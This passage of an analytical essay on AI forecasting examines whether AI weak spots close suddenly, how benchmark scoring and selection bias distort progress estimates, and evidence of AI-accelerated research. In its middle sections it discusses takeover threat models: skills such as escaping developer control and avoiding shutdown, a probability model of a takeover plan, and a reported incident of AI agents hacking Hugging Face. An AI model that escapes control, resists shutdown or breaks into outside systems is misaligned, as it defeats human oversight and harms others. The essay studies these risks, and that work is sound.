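The same improvement would appear as a rise from 80% to 97% on a test that gave credit for each step, but from 11% to 74% on one that scored only the final answer. ARC is stricter still, because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. If errors in a 100-cell grid were independent, raising a model's accuracy per cell from 97% to 99.9% would raise its score from 5% to 90%. Real errors cluster, so the true effect is smaller.

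The argument goes back to *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Earlier researchers had reported that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger. Mertens and colleagues note that such jumps may partly come from scoring rules that give credit only above some threshold.

The usual reply is that the threshold often matters in practice. A proof with one false step proves nothing, and a computer intrusion that fails at the last step gives the attacker no access. Anyone who relies on AI failing at the whole task loses that protection when the whole-task score rises, even if accuracy on each step improved smoothly. Per-step accuracy is still useful as a warning, but only if somebody is tracking it. In the example, a model with a whole-task score of 11% already gets eight out of ten steps right.

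Scoring also can't explain a jump in the underlying accuracy. If a model's accuracy per step rose from 80% to 97% within a month, the improvement would be abrupt on any scale.

### Changes of pace in combined indices

A combined index can remove much of this distortion by putting results from many tests on one scale of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes an index of this kind for mathematics. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and chooses the values that best reproduce which models answered which questions correctly:

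chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If the slope parameter *a* is 1, a model whose ability is 2 below a question's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering it correctly, and a model 2 above has an 88% chance. Scores on a set of similarly difficult questions would rise sharply as models passed that difficulty, but the index records only a steady rise in ability (θ).

Epoch AI analysed four measures: this mathematics index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, its own general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best fit was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started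 higher and rose about two to three times as fast. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 brought a one-off jump and a lasting change of pace. Scoring rules alone can't explain either.

Several other curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Developers began using more test-time compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects. WeirdML showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

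### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second change of pace may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks its staff spent at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees, and internal data. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

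METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People disagree about whether the scores show a jump or a steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger type of model, with the same pace before and after. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that a jump alone is not enough, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast fits quite well. This matches the pattern Epoch AI found for reasoning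 models, though the fit rests on only a handful of models.

If AI is causing the acceleration, later progress may be faster than earlier rates suggest. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall rate of progress. Models improve through more computation and better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

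She calls the estimate very uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so people may still be a bottleneck.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts has looked for abrupt progress in other technologies. It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace, the calculation that gave 57 years for o3 on ARC-AGI-1. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear to judge.

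People brought many of the cases to AI Impacts because they suspected a jump, so ten events in 37 trends overstates how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts instead from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. If a third of those 12 hold up under closer study, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, and even that may be too high.

Many of the jumps had gradual causes. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks a similar jump, the first intercontinental missile, could have been predicted by anyone who watched the speed and range of rockets. Other jumps came from new science, such as nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times as powerful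 by weight as any earlier explosive. A jump often started a faster trend, as when a new class of materials raised the temperature record for superconductors several times within a few years.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to expect larger jumps in AI than in other technologies. But a substantial jump in recent AI progress would raise its estimate of their likelihood, if the jump came on a measure that people had already been working to improve. ARC meets that condition only in part, because o3 did not clearly outscore all earlier methods combined. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, as language models' ARC scores did.

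Even if a large jump is unlikely for any one technology, AI could still have many, because it has hundreds of measurable skills. If 8% of those skills had a large jump, that 8% would probably get most of the attention.

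## Whether the remaining weak spots could close as suddenly

In December 2026, AI systems still did open-ended research badly, learned little from one session to the next and failed most freelance projects. AI closed the gaps in competition mathematics and ARC within months, so it might close these remaining gaps just as fast. People who study AI risk disagree about how much the past supports that expectation.

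### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems lack a certain skill today.
2. They once lacked other skills too, and gained several of them within months of a new training method.
3. Shortly before those gains, their scores were still low.
4. So the lack of the skill today is only weak evidence that AI will lack it next year.

Near-zero scores are weaker evidence that a weak spot will last if weak spots often close suddenly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a weak spot a 30% chance of closing within a year, then learns that the best models score almost zero on it. Suppose also that 90% of the weak spots that will last have scores near zero. If weak spots nearly always close gradually, perhaps only 5% of those about to close still have such low scores. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should multiply the odds of closing by 5/90,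 which lowers the chance from 30% to about 2%. If weak spots often close suddenly, and half of those about to close still have scores near zero, the factor is 50/90 and the chance falls only to about 19%.

The low score lowers the chance in both cases. Past jumps make the low score weaker evidence against another jump, but they do not make it evidence for one. The calculation also does not establish where the 30% comes from, and most of the disagreement is about that.

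One way to make an initial estimate is to extrapolate from the whole history of AI. In 2021 language models could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short pieces of code. People who expect AI to get better at coding and mathematics but gain no new skills, as many do, are predicting a break with this recent history. A five-year plan that reserves a job for people because AI is bad at it today relies on the same prediction.

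This extrapolation supports the claim that AI will gain new skills better than the claim that it will gain a particular skill next year, because it doesn't predict the order in which skills will arrive. A list of famous gains is also a biased sample, and most of the fast gains came in fields that met ARC Prize's two conditions, which are that the base model has enough knowledge and that feedback can be checked.

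### What a missing skill protects against

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra listed skills that would make AI dangerous, including surviving outside a developer's control, making money and avoiding being shut down. Each of these takes long-range planning, reliability and adapting to surprises. If a takeover needs all three, a serious weakness in any one of them would prevent it.

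That protection can disappear quickly. Suppose an AI system's plan succeeds only if its planning, its reliability and its adaptation all hold up, with independent chances of 90%, 90% and 2%. The plan then works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 1.6%

Perfect planning and reliability would raise the overall success rate only to 2%. Improving adaptation from 2% to 80% would bring it to 65%. As long as one skill stays weak, progress in the others barely changes the success rate, but it makes the increase larger when the weak skill improves.

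How suddenly the result changes still depends on how fast the weak skill improves. Chess ratings give a sense of this. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess program must gain about 760 rating points to raise its expected score against the same opponent from 10% to 90%. This takes 15 years at 50 points a year and 18 months at 500 points a year. When an outcome depends on the weakest skill, it changes faster than the skill does, but the change is sudden only if the skill is also improving quickly.

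An AI system might also find a way around a missing skill. Cotra suggested how this could work for long-range planning. Few software projects need one person to work on them for a year, because teams can split most of them into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up the work and keep records while others did the pieces. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

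Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, instead thought people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, rather than rely on this being difficult. A safeguard that depends on a single barrier fails all at once, before anyone has had practice with milder versions of the problem. He preferred defences that people strengthen by dealing with weak systems first. Cotra replied that powerful systems with harmful goals might work together, in which case people could not count on some AIs to keep others in check.

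A milder version of the problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions that the hack came too late for its analysis. The hack showed that AI agents could already break into outside systems, and it gave people the kind of early warning that Narayanan expected.

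### Endless retries or missing ideas

In mid-2025, two researchers who both want AI development to stop debated whether AI's progress on old skills is a reason to expect new ones. One of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gave his view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* In his view, people see AI perform more and more tasks, admit that it does poorly on truly novel ones, and then assume that current research will soon fix this. He asked what justifies that assumption, and thought general intelligence probably requires several ideas that nobody has yet had.

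He compared the reasoning to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only through inventions that had nothing to do with horses. He also thought that when a language model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people consider that the model may be more intelligent than expected but overlook the possibility that the task requires less intelligence than they thought.

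Abram Demski argued that new training methods can raise the limit on what models can do. A model that imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on human preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checked answers raises it again, to whatever a program can test. Developers had found these two methods in four years, and Demski expected them to find more.

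Another participant in their discussions, Mateusz, objected that an optimist who has an answer to every known flaw should still expect unknown ones. People often make this argument about AI safety, where the first unsolved problem might be fatal. Demski replied that developers trying to make AI more capable can try again when they fail, so they don't need a theory that covers every flaw in advance.

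He added that to set off very rapid progress, AI needs only the skills that speed up AI research, and it could then help with the rest. Even an AI with no original ideas could collect and implement everything researchers have published. It might take weeks to build a professor's idea that would take students thirty years.

Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, arguing that retrying gives developers systems that are good at the tasks they thought to test. He had in mind ideas that most researchers never have and a few have once in a lifetime, so giving researchers ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He accepted that AI could speed up the important research but thought it unlikely to more than double the pace. He also argued that much of the recent progress came from learning what people had already written, which developers could do only once.

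During the exchange, Demski lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would outdo people at almost everything by 2030 from 50–60% to about 30%. Major new training methods had arrived only about every two years, so there was time for one or two more before money for ever larger training runs ran short. Benson-Tilsen gave a chance of under 4% that the leading companies' current work would lead to general intelligence by 2030.

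Their disagreement was about original ideas, and it gives little reason to expect AI's weakness in more practical skills to last. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had failed at running a vending-machine business. Benson-Tilsen, though a strong sceptic of the induction, replied that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI soon managed vending machines, drove cars and did other jobs of that sort.

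### What simple failures reveal

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, used a different kind of evidence for missing abilities. He collected tasks that models failed although they could do much harder things. In one puzzle, the model had to slide six pieces on a three-by-three board into a new arrangement in as few moves as possible.

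Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its solution several times and still moved a piece into an occupied square. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, when the answer is 15. One reader pointed out that the distances the pieces have to travel add up to 15, so no shorter solution can exist. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Then, given the same puzzle, it wrote a program and found the answer.

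Sotala concluded that models often apply a familiar pattern without looking closely at the problem. He expected developers to fix the failures in his examples easily, and said this would not change his mind, because the models would still fail on other unfamiliar tasks. Within days, readers reported that OpenAI's newer reasoning models had solved the puzzle, in at least two cases by writing a search program.

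He was right that passing a known test is weak evidence about unknown ones. But if no particular success can count against a view, we have to judge it by its broader predictions. One reader also warned that critics had often cited a task models couldn't do as proof of a basic limit, and the next models did it a few months later.

Sotala had been 70% confident that reasoning models would not change his assessment, but the discussion led him to lower that to 30% at most. He realised that developers could train a model to keep checking whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradictory, and that these checks might catch most of the errors he had listed.

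Simple failures would not make an AI system safe even if they persisted. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a forum post from October 2025, predicts that current methods will ultimately produce systems with a baffling mixture of abilities. A system might do in hours what would take a person a thousand years, yet still get a simple subtraction wrong. Its ability to take over would depend on whether its failures happened to affect something it needed.

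### Reliability

Narayanan expected unreliability to slow AI down for longer. An agent that books travel has to handle many unusual cases, and he thought it would have to learn many of them on the job in real organisations. That takes time, and few customers want to put up with a system's mistakes while it learns. A shopping agent's mistakes can also waste money, whereas a poor draft from a research tool wastes a few minutes.

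He tested whether a model understands its situation by playing rock-paper-scissors with it in a chat. He let it go first, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good, one model answered that he must be good at reading robot minds.

Cotra thought most of the unreliability might come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. If so, developers would not need to fix each application separately. Ten million practice runs in video games might cut the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Many weak spots could then disappear "all at once". She also feared companies would use such a system mainly for their own research, so the public would see little of the change coming.

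Narayanan thought this unlikely but possible. He said he would change his mind if developers produced a practical skill almost entirely in the laboratory, or if, by 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. He also said his views would change substantially if AI companies were letting AI do the work of team leaders and move large sums of money.

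### The predictions and the record

By December 2026 events had tested many of these claims.

| Prediction | Record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demski: by mid-2027, AI does most routine coding and mathematics well | Almost all of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a simple prompt | Borne out early in mathematics |
| Demski: AI speeds up AI research before it matches people in general | METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI | Borne out so far |
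| Benson-Tilsen: AI will not invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting | Major proofs and counterexamples, but no new branch of mathematics | Not refuted |
| Benson-Tilsen: AI will not do insightful science on its own | Original results in mathematics, but rejected papers in machine learning | Doubtful in mathematics, held in machine learning |
| Benson-Tilsen: no model will match those of 2025 with 300 times less training data | – | Untested |
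| Sotala: scores will keep rising where a program can check answers | Large gains in mathematics and programming | Borne out |
| Sotala: models will produce few novel results | Several famous open problems solved | Failed |
| Sotala: models will generalise little beyond checkable fields | 41.3% on freelance projects, but poor open-ended research | Partly failed |
| Cotra: weak spots may disappear all at once | Some closed quickly while others hardly changed | Not so far |
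| Narayanan: AI will stay unreliable in messy real work | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Borne out so far |

Benson-Tilsen had only said that AI probably wouldn't do these things within a few years, so his predictions could still fail.

A commenter on his debate with Demski had set a clearer test. The commenter thought language models were bad at acting independently, but said they would change their mind if models succeeded on realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 may have passed that test in early 2026, since Cotra reports that it solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time.

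Even an attentive expert may get little notice that an AI weak spot is about to close. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles, but said developers might soon overcome them. By February 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he expected to lose a bet about AI and mathematics papers on which he had given 3:1 odds, and thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed.

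That August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. The proof came in November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that it probably contains more Lean code than people had ever written. An argument that long requires great consistency, one of the skills Litt had thought AI lacked. But Claude had an expert to guide it and a program to catch its errors, and most other long projects have no such program.

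It is harder to judge whether the ideas in these results are original. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that Claude's smaller result in August seemed to supply the "new real idea" its problem had needed. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, the number theorist Arul Shankar said, according to The Decoder, that AI models could have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out. Both statements count against Sotala's prediction and the view that AI only recombines what it has read.

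Other assessments are more cautious. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, found that the systems still mostly reused known techniques, with occasional glimpses of original thought. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, said Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Litt asked whether a language model could invent something like the scheme, a concept that underlies much of modern geometry. The famous results of 2026 are proofs and counterexamples, so they do not settle that question.

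Counting solved problems also doesn't show whether the remaining weak spots could close suddenly. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems on them that people had solved with AI by August. It called this weak evidence that discovery was speeding up.

The evidence on AI research fits both sides of the debate about retries. Demski had expected AI to speed up such research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it has. But Benson-Tilsen had said he would learn little from faster progress on the companies' existing work, because he doubted that work led to general intelligence. A commenter on *METR’s 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* expected AI to speed up research by only 1.5 to 2 times, not 10, because new concepts would remain the bottleneck.

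Cotra and Narayanan's dispute over the roles of simulated practice and real use in AI progress also remains open. In 2026, 80,000 Hours still counted the gap between tidy and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. Researchers were measuring it with simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. AI systems did quickly become better at freelance projects, but outsiders don't know how much of that gain came from simulated practice and how much from real use.

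### "Could close suddenly" and "will close soon"

Forecasters have sometimes treated a sudden gain as a sign that everything else would follow soon. Wiblin (2026) describes how the first reasoning models led many people in early 2025 to expect transformative AI within a few years. Later that year, they pushed their forecasts to later dates than they had given before those models appeared.

Even a gap that is likely to close suddenly may be unlikely to close soon. Cotra gave full automation of AI research a 10% chance of happening in 2026, because AI still lacked research judgement and creativity. She thought it much more likely within three to five years. She also wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend ruling it out in the near future. It had not happened by early December, which was the more likely outcome under her forecast.

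Ryan Greenblatt raised his forecast for a similar reason. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. He expected the largest short-term gains on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

How likely a weak spot is to close in a given year is a separate question from how quickly it closes once it starts. Suppose a weak spot has a 15% chance of closing in any given year, and that when it closes, it does so within three months. The chance that it is still open after five years is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. But a low score at any point in those years would not rule out its closing within the next three months.

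If a takeover requires three such skills and their gaps close independently, the chance that all three close within five years is

(1 − 0.44)³ ≈ 18%

If a single new training method would close all three weak spots, the chance that they all close is 56%. Several missing skills therefore make sudden progress much less likely than one does only if they are missing for different reasons. Sotala traced many different failures to one habit, applying familiar patterns without checking that they fit, and Cotra traced unreliability to one or two missing abilities. If they are right, planning, reliability and adaptation could improve together.

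## How the choice of tests biases the prediction

Any estimate of how likely a weak spot is to close starts from how often earlier ones closed. That record comes mostly from skills researchers had tests for, which are not a random sample of what AI does badly. This creates a selection effect, a bias that arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from the ones they want to know about. Some of these effects make closings look more common than they are, and others make AI look weaker than it is.

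### Why weak spots with a benchmark close more often

Researchers mostly build benchmarks for skills that are easy to score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, in which a program compares an answer with a stored one, and 40.7% used no other scoring method. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% set complete real-world tasks.

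The program that scores a test can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. For this reason, METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that AI systems should do better on tasks scored by a program. Current training is therefore likely to improve a skill quickly if the skill has a good benchmark.

Developers then try to raise their scores on the tests whose results they publish. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Anthropic often lists this benchmark first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. This work can produce real skill, but it can also fit a model to the quirks of one benchmark, as ARC material in training data probably did.

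Finally, people remember the weak spots that closed dramatically. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo described the past ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He also named two limitations that seemed real to him, learning on the job and learning from little data. But he didn't count how many limitations had lasted, and without that count we can't calculate how often they are overcome.

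### An invented example

Suppose AI has 100 weak spots, and a program can score AI's answers on 40 of them. Over some period, 30 of those 40 close, and so do 15 of the other 60.

| Weak spots | Number | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic scoring | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Without it | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45% |

An observer who follows benchmarks sees 30 of 40 close, a rate of 75%, although the true rate across all skills is 45%. For skills that nobody measures, the rate is 25%, a third of what the observer would expect. If the observer also forgets five of the ten benchmarks that stayed open, the apparent rate rises to 30 out of 35, or 86%.

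The weak spots that remain are also a different mixture from the original 100. Of the 55 still open, 45 have no automatic scoring. If both rates stay the same over the next period, the share that closes will be

(10 × 0.75 + 45 × 0.25) / 55 ≈ 34%

so even the true past rate of 45% would be too high a forecast.

How far to trust the 25% depends on why the two groups differ. If automatic scoring causes weak spots to close, developers can speed up progress on a neglected skill by inventing a way to score it automatically. But if the skills that programs can score happen to be easier for AI, a new test will change little. AI improved quickly at freelance projects even though humans judged the work, so automatic scoring can't be the whole explanation.

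Some skills that matter for a takeover are hard to score, such as long-range planning in unfamiliar surroundings, while others, such as hacking, are easy to score. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the best score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, according to Epoch AI. For hacking, the benchmark observer's 75% may be the better guide.

### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

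A weak spot can also appear to close because the automatic score measures only part of the job. In its 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the solutions and judged that none was fit to add to the project without changes.

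Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on a typical task. So the model had done much of the work, but its score of 38% overstated how often it had finished the task.

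The follow-up was larger and used better judges. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

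Even after this correction, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that held the record when they were released.

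METR does not take the gap as evidence of a lasting limit. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. But because of the gap, a forecaster should not take a score of 60% on such a benchmark to mean that AI can resolve 60% of real problems unaided.

Automatic scoring can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally correct. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

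Faulty tests matter more as scores rise, because they make up a growing share of the failures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed. If models fail all the flawed problems, these account for a quarter to a half of the remaining 19 points. A weak spot may therefore seem to persist after models have mostly overcome it.

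### What a saturated benchmark shows

Saturation is a tempting way to count closed weak spots, but a benchmark can stop separating models before they master the skill. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and measured how tightly the top five models cluster. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and m the effective number of tasks, the expected noise in the difference is

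SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

and the saturation index is

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 when the five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the actual number of tasks, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. The count depends heavily on m. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks and the top five scores run from 90% down to 86%. The index is 0.86 (high) with m = 20 but 0.05 (low) with m = 400. When Akhtar and colleagues set m to each benchmark's real number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little.

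The index also ignores how high the scores are. If five models all scored 20%, the index would be 1, even though the weak spot remained. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn that a new kind of model can end it, which is roughly what reasoning models did on the AIME. A forecaster who treats every saturated benchmark as a closed weak spot will therefore include some that are still open.

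Hiding the test tasks did not seem to delay saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. The sample also favours tests that developers were already trying to do well on, because benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them.

Even a high score may not show that a model has the skill a benchmark is named after. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. One of their examples is the AIME, which students sit without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME problems therefore can't show whether a model would cope with larger numbers.

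### Biases that make AI look weaker

Benchmark designers look for tasks that AI still fails, so each version of ARC started near zero. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 did very well on ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only the newer result would have badly underestimated the model. Starting each version near zero also makes AI's later improvement look more sudden than it is.

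Building a benchmark from tasks that a model failed can make AI appear to improve even when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 candidate tasks half the time. A designer runs it once on each and keeps the 500 or so that it fails. Its recorded score on the new benchmark is 0%, but if the same model tried again, it would score about 50%. Some of the early progress on a benchmark made this way is regression to the mean.

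Lists of AI's limitations have a similar flaw, because people remove a weak spot once it closes. Kaj Sotala's sliding puzzle, for example, would have dropped off such a list within days. In the invented example, an up-to-date list would contain the 55 open weak spots and none of the 45 that had closed, so a reader could easily conclude that AI never overcomes its limitations.

The best evidence about a weak spot also often describes models that developers have already replaced, because a careful study takes months to run and publish. The newest model in METR's March 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warned that later models might do better. In early 2026, Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had resisted saturation, but scores on its second version rose sharply within months.

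### The "benchmarks and gaps" method

One forecasting method tries to account for unmeasured skills by listing them. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used it in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. They made the forecast for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very rapidly.

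The forecast started with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems from METR. A score of 0 matches the code that comes with a problem, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. The forecast fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026, which is roughly what the best human would achieve.

They then asked what a system with that score would still lack. They described seven gaps and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each one. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

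| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
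| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A simulation drew a value for each gap from a wide range, added up the values and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up the research. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and Jurkovic's was in 2027. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* but got January 2032, or November 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model.

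Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data for only two of the gaps, project length and cost. The other five account for 17.6 months of Lifland's total, 48.4 months of FutureSearch's, and nearly all of the difference between the two totals. Listing the unmeasured gaps shows how much of a forecast depends on them, though it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

The gap for work without tests or clear instructions most resembles the difference between the two groups in the invented example. Jurkovic based part of his estimate on METR's data, which separates tidy tasks from messy ones. On tasks under an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in February 2025 was one that models had passed on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. He reduced his estimate to 3 months because he expected a system that could finish very long projects to have already crossed much of this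 gap. Lifland's 80% range for the same gap was 0.8 to 45 months.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that such lists have a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, but that the pattern deserved attention. The row for "anything they had not thought of" is meant to cover this, but nobody has data on how large it should be. Lifland set his overall forecast at 2030, later than his model's, partly to allow for unknown problems. By December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

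That month, the AI Futures Project replaced the method with a model that extrapolates METR's time horizon. This left the problem of deciding what horizon would be enough to automate coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two measures from real use, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version, the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and AI fully automates coding when uplift reaches 20. Starting from an uplift of u, that takes

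5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's estimate for u was 2, which gives 21 months. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested 4, which gives 13 months. The lowest figure from a METR study was 1.04, which gives 44 months. The survey and the study are probably both biased. Anthropic's staff may overrate their own tools, and METR thought its figure was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join the study. Measuring real work avoids the bias towards skills that programs can score, but the result still depends on who takes part.

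### How a forecaster can correct for selection

The most direct correction is to sample tasks at random from a list made for another purpose, as the MIT study of office work did with a government database. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling. The sample need not be large. In the invented example, a random 20 of the 100 weak spots would estimate the closing rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The 40 weak spots with benchmarks are a larger sample, but their closing rate differs from the rate for all 100 by 30 percentage points.

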